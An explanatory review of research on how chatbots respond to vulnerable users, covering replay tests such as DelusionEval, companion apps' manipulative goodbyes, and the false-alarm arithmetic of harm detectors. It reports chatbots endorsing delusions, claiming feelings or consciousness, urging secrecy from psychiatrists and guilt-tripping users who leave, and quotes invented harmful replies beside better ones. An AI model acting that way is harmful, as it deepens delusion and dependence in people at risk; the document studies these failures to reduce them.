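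These four questions cover the user's habits but not what the chatbot writes, so they would miss some of the cases in earlier sections. A clinician could also ask what the patient and the chatbot talk about, whether the chatbot has ever advised the patient to keep something from their family, and whether it agrees with beliefs that other people doubt. Reading a few of the conversations, with the patient's permission, would be even better, because they may contain reassurances like those in the case Pierre and colleagues described.

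Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on the same idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, which would hardly stand out in usage data, but his sleep and work were suffering and he could not stop thinking about the idol. He and his psychiatrist agreed that he would keep using the chatbot but replace the lovers with two characters who were like caring sisters, and leave out romance. He improved over the next ten days. A single case over ten days can't show that the new characters caused the improvement. The psychiatrist could suggest the change only because the man had explained who he was talking to.

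## Tests of how chatbots respond to a vulnerable user

Psychiatrists usually rely on patients to tell them what a chatbot wrote. Researchers who pose as a vulnerable user can read the replies directly, without monitoring any real users. They can also send the same message to several chatbots and compare the warning signs in their replies.

### Replaying real conversations

DelusionEval, which Moore and colleagues published in August 2026, uses passages from the logs of people who reported delusional spirals. The researchers chose 589 passages of up to 20 messages, from 18 people, in which the original chatbot had clearly shown one of 16 behaviors. Most of the behaviors are possible signs of harm, such as endorsing a delusion, but two are protective: discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence. The researchers replayed each passage to a new model as follows:

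1. The model receives the passage up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply.
2. A second model, GPT-5.1, scores that reply for the behavior.
3. The software discards the reply and puts the original chatbot's reply back.
4. The model receives the passage again, this time up to the user's next message, and writes another reply.

A passage with ten user messages therefore produces ten separate replies from each model, and every model responds to exactly the same messages. For four of the behaviors, the table gives the share of replies that showed each one.

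| Model | Endorses a delusion | Implies it is sentient | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
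| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

Every model showed less sycophancy, delusional content and relationship talk than the original chatbots, and encouraged harm less often, although Grok 4.20 barely improved on the last measure (11.6% against 11.7%). All of the models still showed some of these behaviors. GPT-5.4, for example, almost never endorsed a delusion outright, but it expressed romantic interest in about a fifth of its replies to the romantic passages.

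Comparing results with the original transcripts overstates the improvement, because the passages had been picked for the chatbot's bad behavior and a second attempt will often go better by chance. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet when the researchers ran it again, its rate of delusional content was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. The replayed GPT-4o is therefore a fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is still far lower.

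Newer and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The small Qwen model seldom endorsed delusions or professed love, but it also seldom discouraged self-harm, so a chatbot can show few harmful markers and still fail to help someone in danger.

Moore and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 extra messages, the share of its replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Delusional content became more common too. A longer history contains more bad replies to imitate, but that wasn't the whole explanation. After the researchers adjusted for how often the earlier replies showed the same behavior, each extra 100 messages still went with about 4 percentage points more delusional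 content. (Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so the self-harm comparison may partly reflect which passages were left.)

The replay may understate how often these behaviors occur in real products. It leaves out the company's hidden instructions and any memory of other conversations, which might be one reason GPT-4o did better the second time. The main test also supplies at most 20 messages, and the software discards each reply, so one bad answer can't lead to another. The replay could also overstate the frequency, because the passages contain the original chatbot's mistakes, and a better model might never have got into that position.

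### One delusional history at three lengths

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) at the City University of New York and King's College London tested how conversation history affects five models' responses. They created a long conversation between GPT-5 Instant and a researcher playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the model had taken the name "Anima", claimed to be becoming conscious and joined Lee in keeping a log of evidence.

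The researchers sent each model a new message from Lee, preceded by none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116. In one message he proposes to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Human raters scored the behaviors in each reply from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written it. The risk score averages four behaviors: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it, and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score averages another four: challenging the belief, showing concern, suggesting outside help, and calming the conversation.

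| Model | Risk | Safety | Effect of more history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk was already 1.65 with no history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns, then held steady |

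Some models became worse because they stayed consistent with the earlier replies, as the chatbots in the real logs seem to have done. With no history, GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness. After the full history, in which replies presented as its own had claimed both, it called itself "an emergent mind". GPT-5.2 and Claude used the same history as evidence that Lee was unwell. GPT-5.2 tended to treat his claims as philosophy or metaphor when it had no history, but with the full history it cited his earlier remark that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was still certain of as a red flag for over-reliance. Nicholls and colleagues suspect that the safer models had learned a more stable character in training, but their experiment could not test this.

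Unusually, Gemini often tried to protect Lee while accepting his delusion. For instance, it urged him to stay on his medication so that he could keep cataloguing "glitches". The advice was good, but it relied on the delusion, so if Lee decided that Gemini had misunderstood the simulation, he would lose the reason it had given him to take the medication. A check that looked only for dangerous advice would not catch this problem.

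Praise and warmth did not reliably indicate danger. Some of the most damaging replies contained no flattery, and the warmest replies in the study came from Claude after the full conversation history, when it was urging Lee to get help. A reply that treats the delusion as true is a better sign of danger than one that praises the user.

Chatbots, like readers of transcripts, also have trouble telling whether a user is roleplaying. In the reasoning text that accompanied some of its worst replies, Grok noted that the user seemed to be roleplaying, but it never asked. In DelusionEval, a larger Qwen model justified romantic claims of being "alive" as creative writing, even though the user in that passage wanted to travel the world telling people about the AI's "inception".

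These results seem to conflict with DelusionEval, where GPT-5.4 became worse as the history grew, but the different history lengths may explain this. GPT-5.2 improved between no history and 50 turns, whereas GPT-5.4 started with up to 20 messages and got worse as the researchers added hundreds more. A short history may reveal that the user is unwell, while a very long one may make the model less cautious. The scores are also based on one fictional man and mostly one reply to each message, so small differences between models mean little.

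### The programming interface and the product

Both tests used a programming interface, which lets software send messages directly to a model. Most people use an app or website, where the company may add instructions, filters and other features. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at Princeton, checked whether models respond differently there. The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using 14 opening messages with each of two models, through both the programming interface and ChatGPT. A third model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user open to strange ideas. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand.

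Two assistants graded every reply and rated the strength of each instance of a behavior from 1 to 3. The scores below are average totals per reply, so they can exceed 3.

| Behavior | GPT-4o, programming interface | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, programming interface | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All protective behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
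| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o looked much worse through the programming interface than in ChatGPT. GPT-5 looked slightly better there, though with 14 conversations on each route, that difference could be chance. Researchers therefore can't simply adjust the results from one route to estimate those from the other.

In ChatGPT, the two models suggested outside help about equally often on average (0.81 and 0.85), but at different times. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on, peaking near the end. Suppose one chatbot recommends a doctor in the first five of 20 replies and another in the last five. Both score 25%, but only the second is still recommending a doctor when the user's beliefs are most extreme. Early advice has some value too, since a user may leave after six messages.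 A test should report scores turn by turn because an average doesn't show when the advice was given.

The graders agreed most about whether a chatbot suggested outside help (kappa 0.73). They agreed far less about sycophancy (0.195) and harmful advice (0.128), so those scores are much less reliable.

Results also depend on when a test is run. In August 2025, an earlier run of the same conversation starters found about ten times as much harmful as protective behavior from GPT-5 through the programming interface. By early October, protective behavior was far more common, although the model's name in the interface had not changed. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 and introduced its own tests for emotional reliance and mental health with that update. This probably explains at least part of the reversal.

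### Simulated users who grow attached

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models respond to a user who becomes steadily more attached to the chatbot. A language model played four adults, including a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk. Over up to 12 turns, the simulated user treated the chatbot as more human, grew fonder of it, depended on it more, or did all three. In a control condition, the same characters did none of these.

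According to the main AI judge, every model became more accepting of human qualities and affection as the user escalated. When the user did all three, six of the eight models reinforced the relationship significantly more than in the control condition. Models from the same company behaved more alike than models from different companies, so training choices may matter more than model size.

A second AI judge scored the same 800 conversations and reached the opposite conclusion on 10 of 24 planned comparisons. The judges largely agreed on which models were worst, but often disagreed on whether escalation made a particular model worse. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of any effect. The main judge was also the same model that played the users, so the judge and the simulated users could share blind spots.

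Singh and colleagues chose models that were free to use in April 2026. Newer models have since replaced many of those used in all these tests. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including some where the danger comes from the wider context rather than anything explicitly requested. But a general safety result can't show whether a model claims feelings or confirms delusions less often.

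### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps have a commercial reason to keep people talking, and it is easy to test how they respond to a goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

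On PolyBuzz, 59.0% of the replies were manipulative, compared with 57.0% on Talkie, 31.0% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and could leave or keep talking. People who received the neutral farewell stayed an average of 16 seconds.

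| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Presses for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hints at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
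| Describes physical restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignores the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3% | Not tested |

(Some replies used more than one tactic.)

People stayed after the hint because they were curious, and some replied to the other tactics because they were angry. Many were being polite. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In three-quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. A company that measured only session length would have counted these conversations as successes.

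The hint was the most effective tactic and among the least likely to cause complaints. In a further experiment, people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more inclined to stop using the app. Tactics that used guilt or restraint put people off much more. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay because they are curious.

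An extra minute is not a serious harm, and a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" The experiment can't show what happens when a lonely person hears such things every night. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) comes closer to that situation. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom shared excerpts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to continue, claimed to need their care and, in one case, threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how common these tactics are, but they occurred in relationships that people had chosen for themselves.

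### Harmful replies and better ones

In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, the strongest replies not only questioned Lee's belief but also acknowledged his distress and directed him to other people. When the earlier conversation had encouraged the delusion, Claude also admitted fault and explained why its position had changed. GPT-5.2 sometimes reinterpreted the earlier claims as metaphors, which might feel like a betrayal to a user who had taken them literally. The researchers did not test either approach on real patients.

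The replies below are invented, but most resemble ones from these studies or the cases described earlier.

| Marker and situation | Harmful reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms a delusion: the user thinks strangers are sending coded signals | "You've found the pattern. Keep a record of every signal." | "That sounds frightening. I don't see evidence that they're signalling to you. Who could you talk to about this today?" |
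| Vouches for the user's sanity: relatives want the user to see a doctor | "You're the sanest person I know." | "I can't judge that from here. They know you and they're worried, so please see the doctor." |
| Claims human feelings: the user asks whether the chatbot loves them | "You brought me to life, and I love you." | "I can't love you as a person could. I can tell these talks matter to you." |
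| Competes with other people: the user feels distant from a brother | "He only knows the surface. I know all of you." | "I've only heard your side. What would you like him to understand?" |
| Encourages secrecy: the user plans to hide symptoms from a psychiatrist | "Keep this between us. He wouldn't understand." | "He needs to know this to help you. Shall we write down what to tell him?" |
| Takes over a decision: the user will do whatever the chatbot says about a relationship | "End it tonight. I'll write the message." | "This should be your decision. What would you want to be different if you stayed?" |
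| Accepts veiled suicidal talk: the user describes dying as a next stage | "You sound ready for what comes next." | "Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on it, call emergency services now and ask someone to stay with you." |
| Defends an earlier mistake: the user begins to doubt a shared theory | "We've come too far to doubt it now." | "I was wrong to agree with it, and I'm sorry. Your doubts make sense." |
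| Resists a goodbye: the user says goodnight | "Already? I'll be so lonely without you." | "Goodnight. Sleep well." |

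## How often an automatic alarm would be wrong

Researchers testing a chatbot know that the user is in trouble because they wrote or chose the messages. A company has to find such users among far more who are fine, so even a detector that is rarely wrong about any one person can raise mostly false alarms.

### A rare condition and a good detector

Suppose that 0.15% of a million users show heightened attachment, the share OpenAI estimated for a given week. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

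| Group | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Do not have it | 998,500 | 9,985 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 11,335 |

The detector classifies 99% of users correctly, but only 12% of its alarms are correct (1,350 of 11,335). Unaffected users outnumber affected ones 666 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. The same rates would produce about nine million false alarms a week across the more than 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in February 2026.

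The 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate are assumptions, and the 0.15% prevalence comes from an imperfect detector. If the true prevalence were 0.05%, 4% of alarms would be right, and if it were 0.45%, 29% would be. OpenAI illustrates the same problem with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Real detectors have the same problem. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a filter that caught 96.7% of the suicide-related conversations in its test and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the others. About one in seven of the test conversations concerned suicide, and 87.5% of the filter's suicide alarms were right. If only 0.15% of conversations concerned suicide, about 6% of the alarms would be right.

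*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from live use. It studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs four of the six researchers. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the detector's results, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The detector had flagged all six and five others, so 55% of its alarms were right. That is a good result, but the base rate was 1%, nearly seven times the rate in the worked example. At the example's rate of 0.15%, a detector with the same error rates would be right in about 15% of its alarms. Six cases are also too few to show that the detector catches every case, and the true share it catches could be as low as 54%.

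### The detector for emotional dependence

The best detector that Nguyen and colleagues found for emotional dependence caught 77.5% of true cases (its recall), and 79.3% of the messages it flagged were true cases (its precision). One in five user messages in the test sets was a true case. For every 100 true cases and 400 other messages, the detector wrongly flagged about 20 of the other messages, or 5.1%.

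In the full set of donated conversations, 178 of 12,726 user messages (1.4%) showed emotional dependence. At that rate, the detector would catch 138 of these messages and wrongly flag about 635 others. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that actually show dependence, would fall from 79% to 18%.

The true precision may be higher, because the researchers deliberately made the test hard. Half of the test messages without dependence showed another kind of overreliance that is easily confused with dependence, such as trusting the chatbot's judgment. In the full set, only about 8% of non-dependent messages do. If every false alarm came from these messages, there would be about 108 instead of 635, and precision would be 56%. The detector's real precision on these conversations is probably between 18% and 56%. It would be lower on a general assistant if dependence is rarer there.

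Errors also accumulate when a system checks every message. If each harmless message has a 5.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, and the errors are independent, a user who sends 20 of them has a 65% chance of triggering at least one. A detector with a tolerable error rate per message could therefore flag most of an app's users.

### What improves the odds

The effect of an alarm depends on the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate, which statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio:

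odds after an alarm = odds before × (recall / false-alarm rate)

In the worked example, the ratio is 90 (90% divided by 1%). It raises the odds from 1:666 to about 1:7.4, or one right alarm for every 7.4 wrong ones. A company can improve the result by starting with a higher-odds group or adding evidence that raises the ratio. The table applies several such changes to the same million users.

| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Share right |
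|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm is enough | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Two alarms, with unrelated errors | 1,215 | 100 | 92% |
| Two alarms, when 30% of wrongly flagged users are flagged again | 1,215 | 2,996 | 29% |
| Two alarms, when 80% of wrongly flagged users are flagged again | 1,215 | 7,988 | 13% |
| A different check that passes 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones | 1,215 | 999 | 55% |
| One alarm, in a group where the condition is ten times as common | 13,500 | 9,850 | 58% |

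The second row is less of a solution than it looks, because it treats two alarms about the same person as independent. Whatever caused the first false alarm is usually still present days later. A user who writes affectionately to everyone, or who is in the middle of a long romantic story, will trigger the detector repeatedly. For example, the 27 donated messages that expressed fear of losing the chatbot came from only two conversations, so they are closer to two pieces of evidence than to 27. Repeated alarms can still show that a behavior is persistent, which matters for dependence, but they can't rule out a mistake about what the behavior means.

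Stamatis and colleagues ran their detector four times on each conversation. In September 2025, a single flag sent a conversation to clinicians unless Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught it. The clinicians confirmed 45 of the 276 they reviewed (16%). This produced more false alarms than they could keep reviewing, so in December the researchers required three flags out of four, and the clinicians confirmed 35 of 68 (51%). The two months' conversations differed, so the stricter rule may not explain the whole improvement. It would still have caught the three September conversations in which Ash failed to offer crisis resources. But running the same model four times removes only its random errors, and it may misinterpret the same phrase every time.

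A second check is most useful when it draws on different information. One user of the chatbot Ash had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When later messages contained only the symbols, the safety classifier missed them, but the chatbot recognised the code and gave crisis resources. To detect attachment, a company might look for both a user's remark that only the chatbot understands them and a change in when they log on. It could also ask the user directly. The answer may be untrue, but it is new evidence, and a tactful question does little harm to someone who was wrongly flagged.

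The last row of the table shows the benefit of watching a higher-risk group. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies and calculated how a tool with a likelihood ratio of 10 would perform in different populations. If it predicted suicide in the general population over a year, 0.1% of its alarms would be right. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, the figure would be 17% for suicide and 66% for repeated self-harm.

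Spittal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that these tools are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. In the studies that followed groups of patients, the tools missed more than half of those who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. A system that detects markers in chats may do better, because recognising a statement someone has already made is easier than predicting a future act. But if it were used only on a high-risk group, it would still miss everyone whose risk nobody had noticed.

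### Who gets more of the errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested an Arabic language model on helpline calls and an English one on translations of the same calls. Before any training on such calls, the Arabic model identified 12.8% of the at-risk calls and the English model 38.5%. After training, they identified 74.4% and 76.9%. The test was small, and the models differed as well as the languages, but the result suggests that training on suitable examples can close much of a gap.

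Translating messages into English before screening them may make an alarm less accurate. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested older models on posts about depression and suicidal thoughts in six languages, then translated the posts into English and back. Scores were generally lower on the translated versions. GPT-4o's F1 with step-by-step prompting fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight datasets, which is oddly uniform for such varied material, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

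Error rates can also differ between dialects of English. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion-recognition software on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. African American speakers of African American Vernacular English set the standard for tweets rich in that dialect. One popular model wrongly detected anger in 60% of those tweets that weren't angry, compared with 25% for General American English. A distress detector could make similar mistakes with profanity or banter, although anger itself is not a marker of a harmful relationship. If the detector's false-alarm rate rose in the same proportion, from 1% to 2.4%, the share of alarms that were correct in the worked example would fall from 12% to 5%.

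An alarm may instead miss more cases in some groups. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, discusses research in which software could predict depression from the Facebook posts of White users but not Black users. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* reports that frequent use of "I" was associated with depression only among the White users. De Freitas objects that people may hide their feelings on a public site but disclose them in private, and that newer models may detect more. Both objections are reasonable, but a company would have to test them on its own conversations before assuming its detector works equally well for everyone.

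For autistic users, the closest evidence comes from a questionnaire. *Evaluating the Prodromal Questionnaire-16 for Screening and Prediction of Psychosis* (Basic, Begeer and Ziermans, 2026) found that 34.1% of 1,686 autistic people in the Netherlands scored above the cutoff for possible early psychosis, while 1.1% reported a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis. The most common "symptoms" were being distracted by distant sounds and having thoughts so strong that they were almost audible, which may reflect autism. All five people who reported a new diagnosis a year later had scored above the cutoff, but so had 153 people who did not report one.

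*The association between autism and psychosis* points out that even clinicians may mistake an autistic person's unusual view of the world for psychosis. Software that looked for statements of such views in chats could make the same mistake. Exempting autistic users would not solve the problem, because some of those in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) describe ChatGPT validating their paranoia or intense fixations.

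Roleplayers are the least studied of these groups. Nguyen and colleagues excluded pure roleplay, so their detectors' scores don't provide a false-alarm rate for people who write only fiction. Chu and colleagues had to instruct their labelling model to count only genuine beliefs about the real world and to check whether the user was deep in a roleplay. This may help, but a model that applies the instruction too broadly will mislabel sincere delusions as fiction.

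### Stronger responses need stronger evidence

A false alarm can embarrass someone, interrupt a relationship that supports them or expose a private conversation to a stranger. If the alarm misses a real case, the user may become more isolated or deluded, or die. Those harms are worse, but false alarms can outnumber real cases many times over, so a company has to weigh both kinds of error.

Let p be the probability that an alarm is right, B the benefit of responding to a real case, and C the harm of responding to a false one. A response does more good than harm on average when

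p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C)

The ratios below are invented, but they show how the required precision changes with the response.

| Response | Harm if wrong, compared with benefit if right | Share of alarms that must be right |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot asks how the user is, or suggests calling a friend | One-twentieth | 5% |
| The app ends a romantic roleplay | Half | 33% |
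| The company suspends the account | Equal | 50% |
| The company contacts a relative without consent | Four times | 80% |

A detector with 12% precision would justify only the first response. The required share rises down the table because the harm of a mistake grows faster than the benefit of being right. A suspension may help a dependent user somewhat more than a question would, but it takes away a wrongly flagged user's companion. This assumption can fail in an emergency. If someone writes that they have taken an overdose, the benefit of getting help is so large that a company should accept a much greater chance of being wrong.

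Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar rule without the arithmetic, and add that automated detection alone should not justify a high-stakes response. They also want users and relevant experts to help set the thresholds, which makes sense because B and C depend on whose life the response disrupts. A mistaken suspension can do more harm to a person with few other sources of support, and a well-judged question may also help them more.

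Markers in the chatbot's own messages need less evidence, because replacing a bad draft reply by mistake costs the user only one overcautious answer.

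## Detecting signs without intrusive surveillance

Detecting some signs of harm intrudes on users' privacy much more than detecting others, so it helps to sort the signs by what someone has to observe. A developer can test a chatbot to find out whether it advises people to keep secrets from their families, but to find out whether a particular user is dropping her friends, somebody has to follow her for weeks or ask her.

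| What someone must observe | Markers it reveals | Data needed | Who sees them | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's own replies | Confirming a delusion, vouching for the user's sanity, encouraging secrecy, competing with family, claiming feelings, resisting a goodbye | Test conversations, or live replies with a few messages of context | Developers and outside testers; in live use, software | Strong, because some replies are bad advice whatever happens next |
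| The present conversation | Suicidal statements, "you're the only one who gets me", handing over a major decision | The text of one conversation | The chatbot and any safety software | Good for explicit suicidal statements, weak for dependence; roleplay causes mistakes about both |
| Timing and amount of use | Late nights, more frequent visits, a return soon after deleting the app | Dates and times, without any text | The company, the user and sometimes a parent | Weak alone; a change from the person's usual pattern is more informative |
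| Patterns across sessions | Growing certainty, repeated claims that nobody else understands, rituals that restore the same character | Stored conversations, or counts taken from them | The company, or only the user's device | Promising, but untested as a predictor of harm |
| Life offline | Lost sleep, lost friends, neglected work, failed attempts to stop | The user's answers, or accounts from people who know them | The user, family, friends and clinicians | Closest to the harm itself, but dependent on honest answers |

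A company that kept every conversation would still miss much of the evidence of harm, because the signs closest to actual harm seldom appear in chat logs.

### Methods that need less data

Testing a model before release requires no information about its users. Lindahl reports that the team at Carnegie Mellon hopes developers will eventually run simulated relationships instead of exposing real people to a model's faults. Replaying donated logs is nearly as private, since the same passages in DelusionEval can be used to test each new model. But neither test can find a user who is already in trouble.

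A chatbot has to process a message to answer it, so it can react to a warning sign without anyone storing anything extra. When a user writes that only the chatbot understands her, it can ask about someone close to her, such as her sister, instead of judging her. A second model can check each draft reply, replace a bad one and discard its notes. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes software that blocks replies that violate the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who aren't logged in. OpenAI admitted there that the software had failed to block some replies it should have blocked because it underestimated how serious they were.

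A system that stores nothing can't distinguish the woman's remark on the first night from the same remark on the fortieth. A chatbot that has agreed with someone for 300 messages is also bad at assessing whether it should have, so a separate model is probably a better check.

Detectors on the user's own device could cover a longer period. Nguyen and colleagues ran theirs on their own machines, but the larger models they used would not fit on a phone, and someone would have to test a smaller one before relying on it. Running the detector on the phone keeps its conclusion private, but the company's servers still receive every message unless the chatbot runs there too. The company also can't learn how often the detector is wrong unless some users agree to share results.

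The device could keep counts instead of text. For each day, it could store the minutes the woman spent chatting after midnight and the number of messages in which the detector found dependence, then delete both numbers after four weeks. She could open a page and read that she had chatted after midnight on 11 of the last 14 nights, compared with 3 of the 14 before. She could dismiss this, delete it or show it to her doctor.

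Such a counter would need careful reading because, in testing, the detector for emotional dependence wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless messages. At that rate, 200 harmless messages would produce around ten flags, so a count of ten might mean nothing. A rise from ten to forty with the same number of messages would be much harder to explain as false alarms. The people who most need the count may delete it, and a controlling partner who picks up the phone can read it.

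An app can learn about a user's offline life by asking them. For example, it could ask once a month whether they have tried to use it less and whom they have seen that week, and let them decline to answer. Users will probably answer more honestly if the company promises not to restrict their accounts because of what they say. Those who are deeply absorbed in the chatbot may be the least likely to answer.

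Group statistics can measure a problem without identifying anybody. One method, called randomised response, dates from survey research in the 1960s. In a version for chatbots, each phone would toss a virtual coin. On heads, it would report truthfully whether its detector had found heightened attachment that week. On tails, it would toss again and report "yes" or "no" at random. If π is the true share of users with the sign and r is the share of "yes" reports, then

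r = π/2 + 1/4, so π = 2r − 1/2

A "yes" from any one phone is weak evidence about its owner, since the coin may have produced it, but this randomness also makes the estimate of π noisy. If π is 0.15%, the rate OpenAI estimated for heightened attachment, a million reports give a margin of error of about 0.17 percentage points, larger than the rate itself. A hundred million reports reduce the margin to 0.017 points. ChatGPT has enough users for this, unlike a small companion app. The method would also count the detector's false alarms as real cases.

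Usage statistics, however accurate, don't help individual users. Anthropic's Clio, which summarises conversations without researchers reading them, can show that users are asking a chatbot to run their relationships, but it isn't designed to reach those users.

### What companies do now

OpenAI's safeguards range from a reminder based only on time spent to staff reading private conversations. ChatGPT suggests a break after extended use "in some situations", according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI gives no figures on whether people who see the reminder take a break, or feel better if they do. A reminder triggered by long sessions would also miss many dependent users, since session length did not clearly distinguish them from other users in Milton and colleagues' survey.

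OpenAI reroutes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This requires no lasting record of the user, but it can change the chatbot's manner when the user may be distressed. Some Replika users mourned their companions after an update, which suggests that some people will experience the switch as a loss.

The evidence for OpenAI's changes is about the chatbot's replies and doesn't show that users became less dependent. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest update had reduced undesirable replies about emotional reliance by about 80% in real traffic, compared with the August version of GPT-5. On deliberately difficult conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's automated test, also on difficult conversations, scored the updated model at 97% and the August version at 50%. These comparisons all suggest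 that replies improved, but they can't be ranked against one another because they use different conversations and baselines.

To apply stricter settings to teenagers, a company has to know which users are teenagers. Age prediction estimates this from signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. It spares most adults from showing identification, but the software has to examine everyone's habits to find the minors, and it will misclassify some adults as minors.

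Other safeguards bring in a third person. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate a trusted contact, who must accept the invitation within a week. The process then has four steps:

1. Software detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger.
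2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message giving the general reason and asking them to check in.

The message contains no transcript. OpenAI's reviewers still have to assess the conversation, though, so the user gains privacy from a friend and loses some to strangers. The user can remove the contact at any time. This is a considerate design, and it avoids the worst mistake, which is contacting a relative the user is afraid of. But it covers self-harm only, so it would not alert anyone to a delusion or to months of growing isolation. The most isolated users may have nobody to nominate. OpenAI has published no results from the feature,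 such as how often reviewers reject an alarm or what happens after a contact gets in touch. (Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers who worked with Nguyen, sits on OpenAI's expert council and praises the feature in its announcement.)

Referral to the authorities is the most intrusive safeguard. In August 2025, OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and that it might refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, citing users' privacy. Treating self-harm differently makes sense if a police visit could frighten or endanger a suicidal person, but it leaves few options when someone has already taken an overdose and has no trusted contact.

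### What the law requires

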